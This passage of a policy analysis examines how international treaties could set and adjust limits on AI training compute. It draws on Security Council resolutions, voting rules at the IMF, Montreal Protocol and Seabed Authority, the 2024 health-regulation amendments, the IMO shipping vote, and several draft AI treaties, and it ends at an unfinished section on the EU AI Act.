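The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found that the Security Council has not yet worked out when AI creates a threat under article 39. It also judged that the permanent members do not agree enough even to create a dedicated body. Scher and colleagues propose a smaller role for the Security Council in their draft treaty, in which the treaty's own executive council could refer serious concerns to it. The Security Council would then help enforce a limit that the parties had accepted, rather than set one for all states.

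### A worldwide limit by resolution

If the Council nevertheless ordered every state to forbid training runs above 10^23 FLOP, it could act much faster than states could ratify a treaty. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls by about 8 percent in the seventeen days it took to adopt Resolution 1373, but by almost two-thirds in the seven months it took to adopt Resolution 1540.

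Governments would still need domestic law to stop a company. In the United States, a 1945 statute lets the president carry out Council sanctions by restricting dealings with foreign countries and their citizens. It does not clearly cover an American company that trains a model at home, so Congress would probably have to act.

The permanent members could also write exemptions for themselves. If the Council copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, government laboratories would fall outside it, and Washington or Beijing might claim that state-licensed companies did too. Kenya could protect one of its universities in the same way, but it has no veto to stop the Council from closing that loophole for every state except the permanent members. The Council has granted selective exemptions before. In 2002, after the United States threatened to end UN peacekeeping missions, the Council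 gave peacekeepers from countries outside the International Criminal Court a year's protection from the court.

Each update to the limit would require a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The Council could leave updates to a committee, but its committees normally need consensus among all fifteen members. If the limit had no end date, a single permanent member could keep it in force after it became outdated, but adding an end date would let any permanent member abolish the limit by blocking its renewal.

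The Council could be more useful once the United States and China had agreed on a limit between themselves. It could then require other states to stop developers from using their territory to evade that limit, much as Resolution 1540 closes gaps in weapons treaties. To meet Talmon's test of broad support, the permanent members would need to accept the same limit for their own companies and consult the other 188 UN members before settling the text, rather than six days before the vote.

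## Whether power to change limits drives states away

The Security Council can bind nearly every country because nearly every country already belongs to the UN. A new AI treaty would have to attract members, and a government that fears later limits can refuse to join. How many states refuse may depend on whether the treaty lets them opt out of those limits.

### What the theory predicts

In "The Rational Design of International Institutions" (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal assumed that governments design treaties deliberately to solve particular problems. They predicted that treaties would be more flexible when the future was uncertain, because a rule that suits states today may not suit them in ten years. They also predicted that uncertainty would make each state want more control over decisions. These predictions conflict for an adjustable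 limit, because the faster AI changes, the more a treaty needs a body that can lower the limit, but the less willing a government will be to let others decide when to do so.

In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal wrote that governments fear losing sovereignty through treaties. The loss may be no more than an unwelcome result on one issue, but a state can also lose authority over a whole subject. They thought delegation caused the greatest unexpected losses, since a government cannot foresee everything an international body will do. They expected states to protect themselves with vaguer duties, non-binding rules or weaker institutions.

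George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deep treaties tend to attract fewer members, and including reluctant states tends to make a treaty shallower. In a 1998 article they argued that a group can soften this trade-off by starting with the most eager states and admitting others later. This would be difficult for an AI treaty, because starting without the United States or China would leave out many of the developers that most need to be restrained.

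Some invented numbers illustrate the choice facing a single state. Suppose the original limit will soon be outdated, so the treaty is worth only as much as the next change to it. The state would gain 10 units from a good change and lose 30 from a bad one, which would hurt its industry for little extra safety. Staying out is worth 0. If p is the probability that the change is good, joining without an opt-out is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75 percent.

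If a state can opt out, a bad change harms it less, say by 1 unit of diplomatic embarrassment. But a rival can opt out too, and a good change is worth nothing to the state if the rival rejects it. If a change is good with probability p, a good change that the rival accepts is worth 10 units, and the rival rejects a share q of good changes, then the expected value of joining is 10p(1 − q) − (1 − p).

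| Treaty | Value if 80% of changes are good | Value if 70% are good |
|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | 2 | −2 |
| Opt-out, and the rival rejects half of good changes | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Opt-out, and the rival rejects nine-tenths of them | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The warier state (last column) joins only if it can opt out. The more trusting state would join anyway, and it does better without opt-outs if the rival rejects more than about 72 percent of good changes. So opt-outs can bring in members, but they do the most damage when a single rival's refusal makes a change worthless.

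### What the treaty data show

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. She recorded each agreement's clauses and the problems it was meant to solve. As the theory predicts, agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to last for a fixed period, after which the parties could renegotiate. But the sample contains only concluded agreements, so it cannot show how many drafts failed because a state disliked a clause.

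Koremenos and Allison Nau studied withdrawal terms in "Exit, No Exit" (2010), including how the right to leave can encourage states to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses their data to judge how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI treaty. Finke recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that a party could respond if a country outside the treaty began building one. Only about 28 percent of the 86 agreements compared have notice periods that short.

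In "The Concept of International Delegation" (2008), Curtis Bradley and Judith Kelley divided international delegation into eight types, from giving advice to making law. They argued that how much sovereignty states lose by delegating depends on the type of authority, the legal force of the decisions and the body's independence from states. They did not measure how many states each type deters, but their framework suggests that two bodies with the same formal power over a limit could worry governments to different degrees if one consisted of government delegates and the other of independent experts.

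The most direct test of whether deeper treaties attract fewer members is a 2013 analysis of more than 200 global environmental treaties by Thomas Bernauer and three colleagues. They broke depth into separate features and estimated how each affected the number of states that joined. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement clauses had no such effect. Financial or technical help clearly increased membership, and procedures for settling disputes tended to increase it too.

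For an AI treaty, this suggests that a numerical limit may deter more states than inspections would. However, the study did not cover powers to change limits without ratification, and negotiators may include strict clauses only when they already expect states to accept them. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, although its adjustments bind parties without an opt-out. Such a power therefore need not drive states away, at least when a treaty also offers money and penalises states that stay out.

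Membership figures can also be misleading when a treaty allows opt-outs. Norway counts as a full member of the whaling convention, although it is not bound by the zero catch limit. Judging whether opt-outs help requires checking which states accepted each change.

### The health amendments of 2024

The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, can amend the International Health Regulations, and an amendment binds every party that does not reject it by the deadline. In January 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States proposed a broad package of amendments. Other governments added their own, bringing the total to more than 300. The assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024.

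The main amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help countries carry out the regulations, and duties to improve access to vaccines and medicines. The WHO's director-general notified governments on 19 September 2024. They had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or enter reservations, and the new rules took effect on 19 September 2025.

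Eleven of the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations rejected the amendments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons. The other seven, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines, said they had not completed their domestic approval procedures. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, attributed the rejections outside the United States mainly to concerns about national sovereignty, but that does not fit the reason these seven gave.

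A faster timetable probably caused some of the rejections. Governments had 18 months to reject an amendment until 2024, when an earlier change cut this to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected that change, so they kept the longer deadline. Even the longer deadline was too short for the Netherlands, which told the WHO in February 2025 that its parliament would not finish by March 2026.

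### The American claims and the text

US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio announced the American rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The HHS press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), asserted that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit".

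This is wrong, because the regulations define the director-general's temporary recommendations as non-binding advice, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that the amendments did not change that. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, replied that the WHO cannot mandate lockdowns. Dalton (2025), in *International Health Regulations amendments*, told the British Parliament that nobody had proposed such a power during the negotiations. The regulations come closer to discouraging restrictions than to imposing them, because they require a country that seriously disrupts international travel to give the WHO its reasons.

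In their joint statement, which HHS published the same day, the secretaries were more careful and did not mention lockdowns. They objected that the amendments expanded the WHO's role in emergencies and gave it undue influence over American health policy. That is a matter of judgment, since advice can be hard to ignore when other governments follow it. They also claimed that the amendments "compel countries to adopt digital health documents", but the new text allows digital or paper documents.

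The secretaries had a better case on free speech. The amendments require countries to develop the capacity to communicate about health risks, which includes addressing misinformation and disinformation. Switzerland had the same worry but accepted the amendments with a reservation promising to protect freedom of expression under its own constitution. The United States could have tried this too, so it did not have to reject all the amendments over speech.

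In *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, Phelan and Gostin (2025) welcome the amendments as evidence that the assembly's power to make rules is broad. A sovereigntist could accept their legal analysis and still find it alarming. A government that expects the power to grow may reject a mild change to avoid encouraging stronger ones.

### How governments and parliaments used the ten months

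Switzerland opened a public consultation on amendments to the International Health Regulations in November 2024, and its cantons replied over the winter. The Federal Office of Public Health's *Amendements au Règlement sanitaire international (2005)* (2025) includes a reply from the canton of Aargau dated 26 February. The government decided in June and notified the WHO on 10 July, so it had enough time to consult the public and respond to a specific objection.

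British officials across government reviewed the amendments and found that the country already met all but three of the new obligations. Parliament did not vote on the amendments. In a statement five days before the deadline, Dalton told members that the government had already accepted them.

In Austria, the opposition brought the issue to parliament. In the motion *Widerspruch gegen die Änderungen der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften der WHO*, Giuliani-Sterrer (2025) called in April for the government to reject the amendments, complaining partly that the assembly had broken its own rule on circulating proposals to members in advance. On 9 July, critics accused the government in an urgent motion of accepting far-reaching obligations without any public or parliamentary debate (Austrian Parliament, 2025). Austria then rejected the amendments on the ground that parliament had not yet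 approved them. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, though the constitutional reason might have been enough alone.

Germany's cabinet approved a draft statute only on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline, so the government rejected the amendments to give parliament time. The Bundestag's health committee held a public hearing on 13 October (Sule, *Strengthening Global Health Preparedness*, 2025). The full Bundestag passed the statute on 6 November (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, 2025), and the Bundesrat agreed on 19 December. Germany then withdrew its rejection.

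The amendments were in force for 184 of the 197 parties at the time, according to a WHO tally from spring 2026 in Shideed and Barragán Montes, *Update from the World Health Organization*. In Germany, the opt-out answered the objection that governments bypass parliaments, because the amendments did not bind the country until its legislature had voted. It did much less to satisfy British critics, whose government could accept the changes by doing nothing. It let the United States avoid a new obligation but did not settle the country's dispute with the WHO.

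The amendments also required little of most countries. Governments mainly had to prepare, consult and report, and no company had to abandon a product. So the amendments' acceptance by 184 parties is weak evidence that as many would accept a lower limit on a valuable industry.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, tried to impose a much more expensive rule. Its Net-Zero Framework would set yearly targets for the greenhouse gas emissions from a ship's fuel per unit of energy. Ships that missed the targets would have to buy "remedial units", at a price depending on how far they fell short. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. The framework would be an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships.

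MARPOL uses tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent. Once two-thirds of the parties voting adopt an amendment to an annex, it takes effect unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects on its own can exempt itself from the obligation, but its shipping companies still bear the cost, because parties must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than others. If the United States objected, for example, an American ship would still face the rule when it called at Rotterdam.

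In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16. The United States then campaigned against it. Four days before the October meeting that was to adopt it, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened supporting countries with port fees, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on officials. President Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

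The United States also wanted to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, so that the framework would take effect only after two-thirds of the parties, together holding half the world's shipping tonnage, had formally accepted it. MARPOL allows the parties to choose explicit acceptance when they adopt an amendment. Opponents of tacit acceptance could argue that a charge on emissions was too important to approve by silence. Supporters could answer that the IMO had used tacit acceptance for decades, and that explicit acceptance might take years or never happen.

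On 17 October 2025, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained even though the EU supported the framework. The vote shows that enthusiasm had fallen sharply since April, but not how much of the fall was due to American threats, because some governments also had doubts about the cost.

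The framework survived another attempt to weaken it in September 2026 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In November, most states that spoke at a working group still supported its main design (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). But several delegations now argued that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). This is an objection to mission creep, which a state can raise under any voting rule.

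The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December and did not reopen the adjourned session. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the choice not to vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for blocking progress.

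Members instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how the outline softens the framework. A single set of targets would replace the original two, at least at first, and companies could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Tonga warned that the outline postponed the main disagreements, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said island states were willing to pursue their case elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

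The United States has stayed in MARPOL and fought the change before adoption, when it could still stop the rule for everyone. The dispute suggests that a power to change rules may drive away fewer states than its critics predict, and that parties use the power less than the treaty's text allows. An opt-out did not satisfy the United States because it mainly objected to a charge that American companies would pay abroad whether or not their government had accepted it.

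### Whether an AI limit could survive opt-outs

Suppose a treaty body lowers the limit on AI training runs from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and Kenya opts out. Little changes at first, because Kenya does not have enough chips for the largest runs. The other parties could refuse to sell it more chips until it accepted the new limit, which would also stop developers from moving there.

An American or Chinese opt-out would be far more damaging. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold difference in permitted computing is worth about 15 months of progress. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China accepted a limit of 10^23 and the United States stayed at 10^24, the American lead could grow to roughly 22 months. If the United States accepted the lower limit and China did not, China could lead by about eight months. These rough figures assume that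 both countries train at their limits and progress at the same pace. But neither government would knowingly accept such a gap, so if one opted out, the other would almost certainly follow.

The parties could borrow the shipping treaty's approach and apply the limit to any model sold in their markets, wherever it was trained. That would make opting out expensive for a developer that wanted foreign customers. But a model can be dangerous without being sold, and the rule would not restrain a developer that used its model mainly at home or a government that wanted the model for its armed forces.

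The treaty could also cancel a new limit for everyone if either leading state rejected it. This would prevent a one-sided disadvantage, but it would effectively give each of the two states a veto. Finke would instead let a state withdraw from the whole treaty in extraordinary circumstances. A government would use that right less readily than an opt-out, because withdrawal would end its rivals' restraint as well as its own obligations.

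Seven of the eleven governments that objected to the health amendments in 2025 rejected them because they needed time for domestic approval. A right to delay would give governments that time. An AI treaty could let a government postpone a new limit for 60 days while its parliament voted, provided that nobody in the country began a run above that limit in the meantime. The government would need a domestic law that allowed it to block such runs.

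Sixty days would be very short compared with the time the health amendments took. Germany took 15 months from the WHO's notice to the Bundesrat's consent, so its parliament would need to approve a range of limits in advance or vote much faster. The ordinary timetable would be too slow for AI. Almost 16 months passed between the adoption of the amendments and their entry into force. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls to about a tenth in that time, which would cancel the whole cut from 10^24 to 10^23 before it took effect.

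## Voting rules that great powers accept

A leading state that cannot opt out of a lower limit will want some other protection before it joins, and the voting rule can provide it. If no change can pass without its vote, or without votes from a group that shares its interests, the state can agree in advance to be bound by whatever passes. It gives general consent to the procedure, and its power to block changes replaces specific consent to each one.

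### The veto and weighted votes

Article 27 of the UN Charter lets any permanent member of the Security Council veto a decision, except on procedural questions, which any nine members can decide. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a decision pass without supporting it. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state who oversaw American planning for the UN, later wrote that the United States would not have stayed in the organization a day without its veto.

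The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly according to their quotas, their financial shares in the fund. Changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States had 16.52 percent, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), so it could block any change. This veto is hard to remove because a reform that took the American share below 15 percent would itself need American votes.

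Groups of members can also block a change. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* gives figures showing that, after a round of reform, Germany, France, Britain and Italy together held 16.6 percent of the votes, enough to block a change, while Brazil, Russia, India and China held 13.7 percent, which was not enough.

### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass by two measures. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) allowed adjustments by two-thirds of the parties voting, if those parties also accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The consumption requirement favoured rich countries, which used most of these chemicals.

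In 1990 the parties agreed to drop the consumption test. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) requires the two-thirds majority to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting, which gave developing countries a veto as a group. The United States accepted the change even though it became one vote among the developed countries, so a great power does not always insist on its own veto. The old formula would also have shifted influence from countries that stopped using the chemicals to those that kept using them.

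The Global Environment Facility (2023) funds environmental projects in developing countries. If its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries, and the supporters must have given 60 percent of all contributions since the fund began. Donors and recipients can therefore each block the other. Amending the fund's founding document requires consensus.

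### How the seabed rules changed to win over industrial states

In 1982 President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on deep-sea mining. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman 1994) lists the American objections. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the council of the new International Seabed Authority, other states could outvote it on matters important to its economy, and amendments could bind it without the Senate's approval. Most other industrial states signed the convention but held off ratifying it.

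Negotiators rewrote the rules in an agreement that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none. *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) divides much of the 36-member council into chambers. Three chambers have four seats each, for major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and major exporters. The developing countries elected to represent special interests or their regions form another chamber. When consensus fails, most decisions on important matters need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three states in a four-member chamber can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

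The agreement also guaranteed the United States a council seat among the consumers if it joined, which partly answered the objection about the Senate. An amendment to the mining rules can still bind every party once three-quarters have ratified it, but the council must first approve it by consensus, so an American delegate could block it before the Senate needed to.

Oxman argues that the power to block also helps a state get decisions it wants, because others have to negotiate with it. Germany, France, Japan and Britain had all joined the 1994 agreement by 1997. But a well-designed voting rule can remove a government's stated objections without producing the votes it needs at home. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under an American statute.

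### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to a UN commission. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Baruch based the plan on an earlier American report, which had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. He added penalties and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. He explained in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which would leave too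 little time for long debates. He also wanted the line between dangerous and harmless activities to be open to revision as science advanced, much as an AI council might move a limit on training. He did not propose a voting rule for changing that line.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing controls afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. Most UN members were then closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which could expect to be outvoted without a veto.

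The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko called the ban contrary to the UN Charter but accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority. The plan never took effect. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution on atomic control that the Security Council had backed by 9 votes to 2, according to a note published by the U.S. State Department. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

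Some delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic" from the start, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. But keeping the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and that Gromyko was later certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world.

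Gromyko's distinction between inspection and punishment may be more useful to AI negotiators. A state that demands a veto over sanctions might let a majority decide where inspectors go or how they measure training efficiency. The Soviet offer is only weak evidence for this, because it was easy to make when no inspections were imminent.

### Ten states vote on a lower limit

Suppose ten states vote on lowering a limit on AI training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and none abstains. Their hypothetical shares of the world's AI computing power are 45 percent for A, 20 for B, 10 for C, 7 for D, 5 for E, 4 for F, 3 each for G and H, 2 for I and 1 for J.

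| Rule | Needed to lower the limit | What A needs to block | What B needs to block | Can the five smallest states block together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 states | Four allies | Four allies | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 7 states | Three allies | Three allies | Yes |
| Weighted, as at the IMF | 85% of computing power | Nothing | Nothing | No, they have 13% |
| Double majority, Montreal 1987 | 7 states with at least 50% | One ally, if it is B, C or D | One ally if it is A, otherwise three | Yes |
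| Double majority, Global Environment Facility | 6 states with at least 60% | Nothing | One ally if it is A, otherwise three, such as C, D and E | Yes |
| Chamber of A, B, C and D, as at the Seabed Authority | 7 states, with no more than two of the chamber opposed | Two allies from the chamber | Two allies from the chamber | Yes |

If A is the United States and B is China, only the weighted rule lets each country block a change alone. China would have good reason to reject the Global Environment Facility's formula, under which the United States could block a change alone but China could not.

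The weighted rule also has a flaw, because computing power can change quickly. If A doubled its computing power and nobody else added any, B's share would fall from 20 percent to just under 14, and B would lose its veto. A rule based on current shares would thus reward states for building more data centres, even though the treaty is meant to restrain AI. Negotiators could fix the shares at a past date, or give the two leading states a special position by name, as one draft AI agreement does with a US-China council.

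### What each veto costs

Giving states a veto over changes makes them more willing to join a treaty, but it also makes the treaty harder to update. If each veto holder has an 80 percent chance of accepting a needed change, and each decides independently, the change will pass 64 percent of the time with two veto holders and only 33 percent of the time with five. Real governments bargain, so one that would otherwise refuse may demand concessions instead, though negotiating them takes time.

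The IMF's members agreed in December 2010 to increase quotas and reform its board. American law required Congress to approve any change in the American quota, and by April 2015 most members had accepted the reforms but the United States had not (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The reforms took effect in January 2016, after Congress approved them. A government's veto can therefore become its legislature's veto. Sovereigntists may welcome this, but five years would be too long to wait for a change to an AI limit.

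The harm from a veto also depends on which changes it covers. If A can veto only reductions in the limit, it can keep the limit at 10^24 FLOP while training becomes more efficient. This in effect loosens the treaty without a vote.

A veto over raising the limit, by contrast, preserves the existing protection, but it could let one state hold everyone to a limit that had proved needlessly strict, as a minority does with the whaling ban. That mistake would cost money and prevent some useful research. A state that fears an irreversible accident would still do better to risk an overly strict limit, which could rise later if the holdout changed its mind.

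Great powers will probably care most about being able to veto a lower limit, but that veto is more dangerous to grant than a veto over raising it. A compromise would let a double majority lower the limit enough to offset measured gains in efficiency, but require both leading states to consent to any deeper cut or any increase.

### Limits that tighten by default

A treaty can reduce the damage from vetoes by setting a default that applies when the parties don't agree. The original Montreal Protocol scheduled a 50 percent cut in CFCs for 1998. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A country that opposed the cut therefore needed a large coalition to stop it. The parties never tested this clause, because they adopted faster cuts in 1990.

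Defaults can also favour permission. If the Seabed Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless the council rejects it, normally within 60 days, by two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber.

An AI treaty could reduce its limit each year to a sixth of the previous year's level unless the parties voted for a pause under the 1987 formula. State A would need six other states to stop a reduction, but it could block a pause alone because the other states together have less than two-thirds of the computing power. Consent would also be more specific than under an open-ended power, because each legislature would see the schedule before ratifying the treaty.

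But a schedule relies on a forecast of efficiency gains. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the limit after two years would be 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the 1.1 × 10^23 needed to train a model as capable as those first allowed. The treaty would have become four times stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. The parties could correct the schedule each year from measured data, but they would then have to agree on a voting rule for the correction. A great power might also refuse to ratify a schedule that it could not stop alone.

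### The objection of states without special votes

States without a veto or extra votes object that giving these to other states contradicts sovereign equality. They would also bear the risks of a dangerous model, even if they had done nothing to create those risks. Votes based on computing power would give the most influence to the countries whose companies the treaty is supposed to restrain.

Defenders of special votes usually answer that there would be no treaty without them. When smaller states attacked the veto at the UN's founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show what defeating the veto would do. Some developing countries accepted a similar argument about the seabed. According to a United Nations record of the debate, Mexico, an early party to the convention, said it had promoted the talks that produced the 1994 agreement.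 This is a strong argument for accepting special votes, but it rests on bargaining power and does not make them fair.

Another reply is that the leading states would give up the most. This justifies giving them some extra influence over how fast a limit falls, but not over inspections in other countries, where all states have a similar stake.

Smaller states can ask for a group veto in return, like the one that developing countries gained under the Montreal Protocol. It would stop the great powers from writing exemptions for themselves, though it would not let smaller states force a reluctant great power to accept a lower limit. The veto would work only if enough members of the group kept voting together under pressure, such as the American threats before the 2025 shipping vote. A secret ballot would make members harder to threaten, but it would also hide each government's vote from its own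 citizens.

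## Who may move the limits in draft AI agreements

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several agreements that would limit AI training, but they disagree widely about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a FLOP limit. The strictest bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another bans them above 10^25, and two ban them above 10^27. Three of the four also require licences or monitoring for smaller runs, starting at 10^22 FLOP in the strictest proposal and at 10^25 in the other two. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the thousandfold gap between the highest and lowest bans equals almost four years of progress. A body with unrestricted power to change the limit could move a treaty from the highest of these limits to the lowest with three tenfold cuts.

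### A council of two or a council of fifteen

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have a council of the United States and China make the final decision on changes to the limits. A technical body under a director-general would test models trained within the limits and propose changes. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues want a small council because the limits can be changed faster when fewer governments have to agree. They also think requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

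Either the United States or China could also tighten the rules alone. Every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. A Brazilian company planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore need both countries' consent. If one country's inspectors refused every request, the limit would in effect fall to 10^22 for everyone, even if the formal limit stayed at 10^24. The United States and China might hold back from refusing each other's runs for fear of retaliation, but Brazil would have no inspectors with which to retaliate.

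Two months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, from the same institute, had published a very different scheme in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared online with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Under its *Article III*, an executive council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, with one vote each. The council would spend 24 hours seeking consensus on a new limit, after which a majority of those voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, and the United States and China could both be outvoted. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that they are not well versed in international law and offer the draft only as an illustration, so the voting rule may not be a firm position.

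The rest of that treaty is much harder to change. Under *Article XIV*, an amendment passes only if every party accepts it or, when the council recommends it, if no party rejects it within 90 days. But a council majority can change definitions and methods, including those in the article on training limits. So a small country could block a rewording of the treaty's purpose but not a cut in a training limit from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP, which would probably affect it far more.

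Scher and colleagues would let their two-member council adopt amendments as well, and these would bind every party. Other governments could recommend changes, join some debates by invitation and attend a review conference every three years. The council could admit more members only if both existing members agreed.

A government that disliked the result would find it hard to leave. It would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, other countries could sabotage or bomb its facilities if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These terms would make it hard for a country to leave and start a race, but they also mean that staying would be almost no evidence that it accepted a new limit.

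### Drafts that give the decision to someone else

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a "Moratorium Threshold" in its second article. It borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations, so states would accept the cap before they knew which body would enforce it.

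*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under it, crossing a compute threshold would lead to compulsory audits instead of an automatic ban. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable.

This makes the exact threshold less important, because a harmless project faces an audit rather than a ban if the threshold is somewhat too low. It also gives the institutes more discretion than a council that can only change a number. China was not a founding member of the network that governments launched in November 2024, so Beijing would probably want to join it, or want a different network, before letting any network stop Chinese projects. Each country would also need a law allowing its institute to halt a company's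 work, since the British and American institutes began as testing bodies without that power.

### When a limit should rise

Finke asks when governments should relax a limit. None of the eight treaties or treaty families in the survey sets out conditions that would show its purpose was achieved and end it for everyone. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

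1. Accuracy, meaning whether the condition reflects the real level of risk.
2. Preservation of sovereignty, meaning whether a government can still act on its own judgment.
3. Verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks sovereignty high because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a government that feels trapped by an agreement is more likely to cheat. Sovereignty ranks below accuracy because Finke assumes that governments willing to sign such an agreement would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that feared AI less would probably put sovereignty first.

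The two leading criteria conflict when experts decide. A council of scientists might judge the risk accurately, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter or how cautious to be. Finke would therefore have a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, but the parties would decide. The parties would have five years to agree. If they failed, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

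This protects sovereignty well, but it favours any government that wants the limit to disappear. Such a government could refuse both the conditions and the extension, since an extension also needs agreement. The plan also provides for raising the limit but not for lowering it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after five years a limit fixed at 10^24 FLOP would allow models that would have needed about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

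Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice and would also require the withdrawing state to give up its chips. Finke would remove the right to withdraw altogether if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### The threshold in the EU's AI Act

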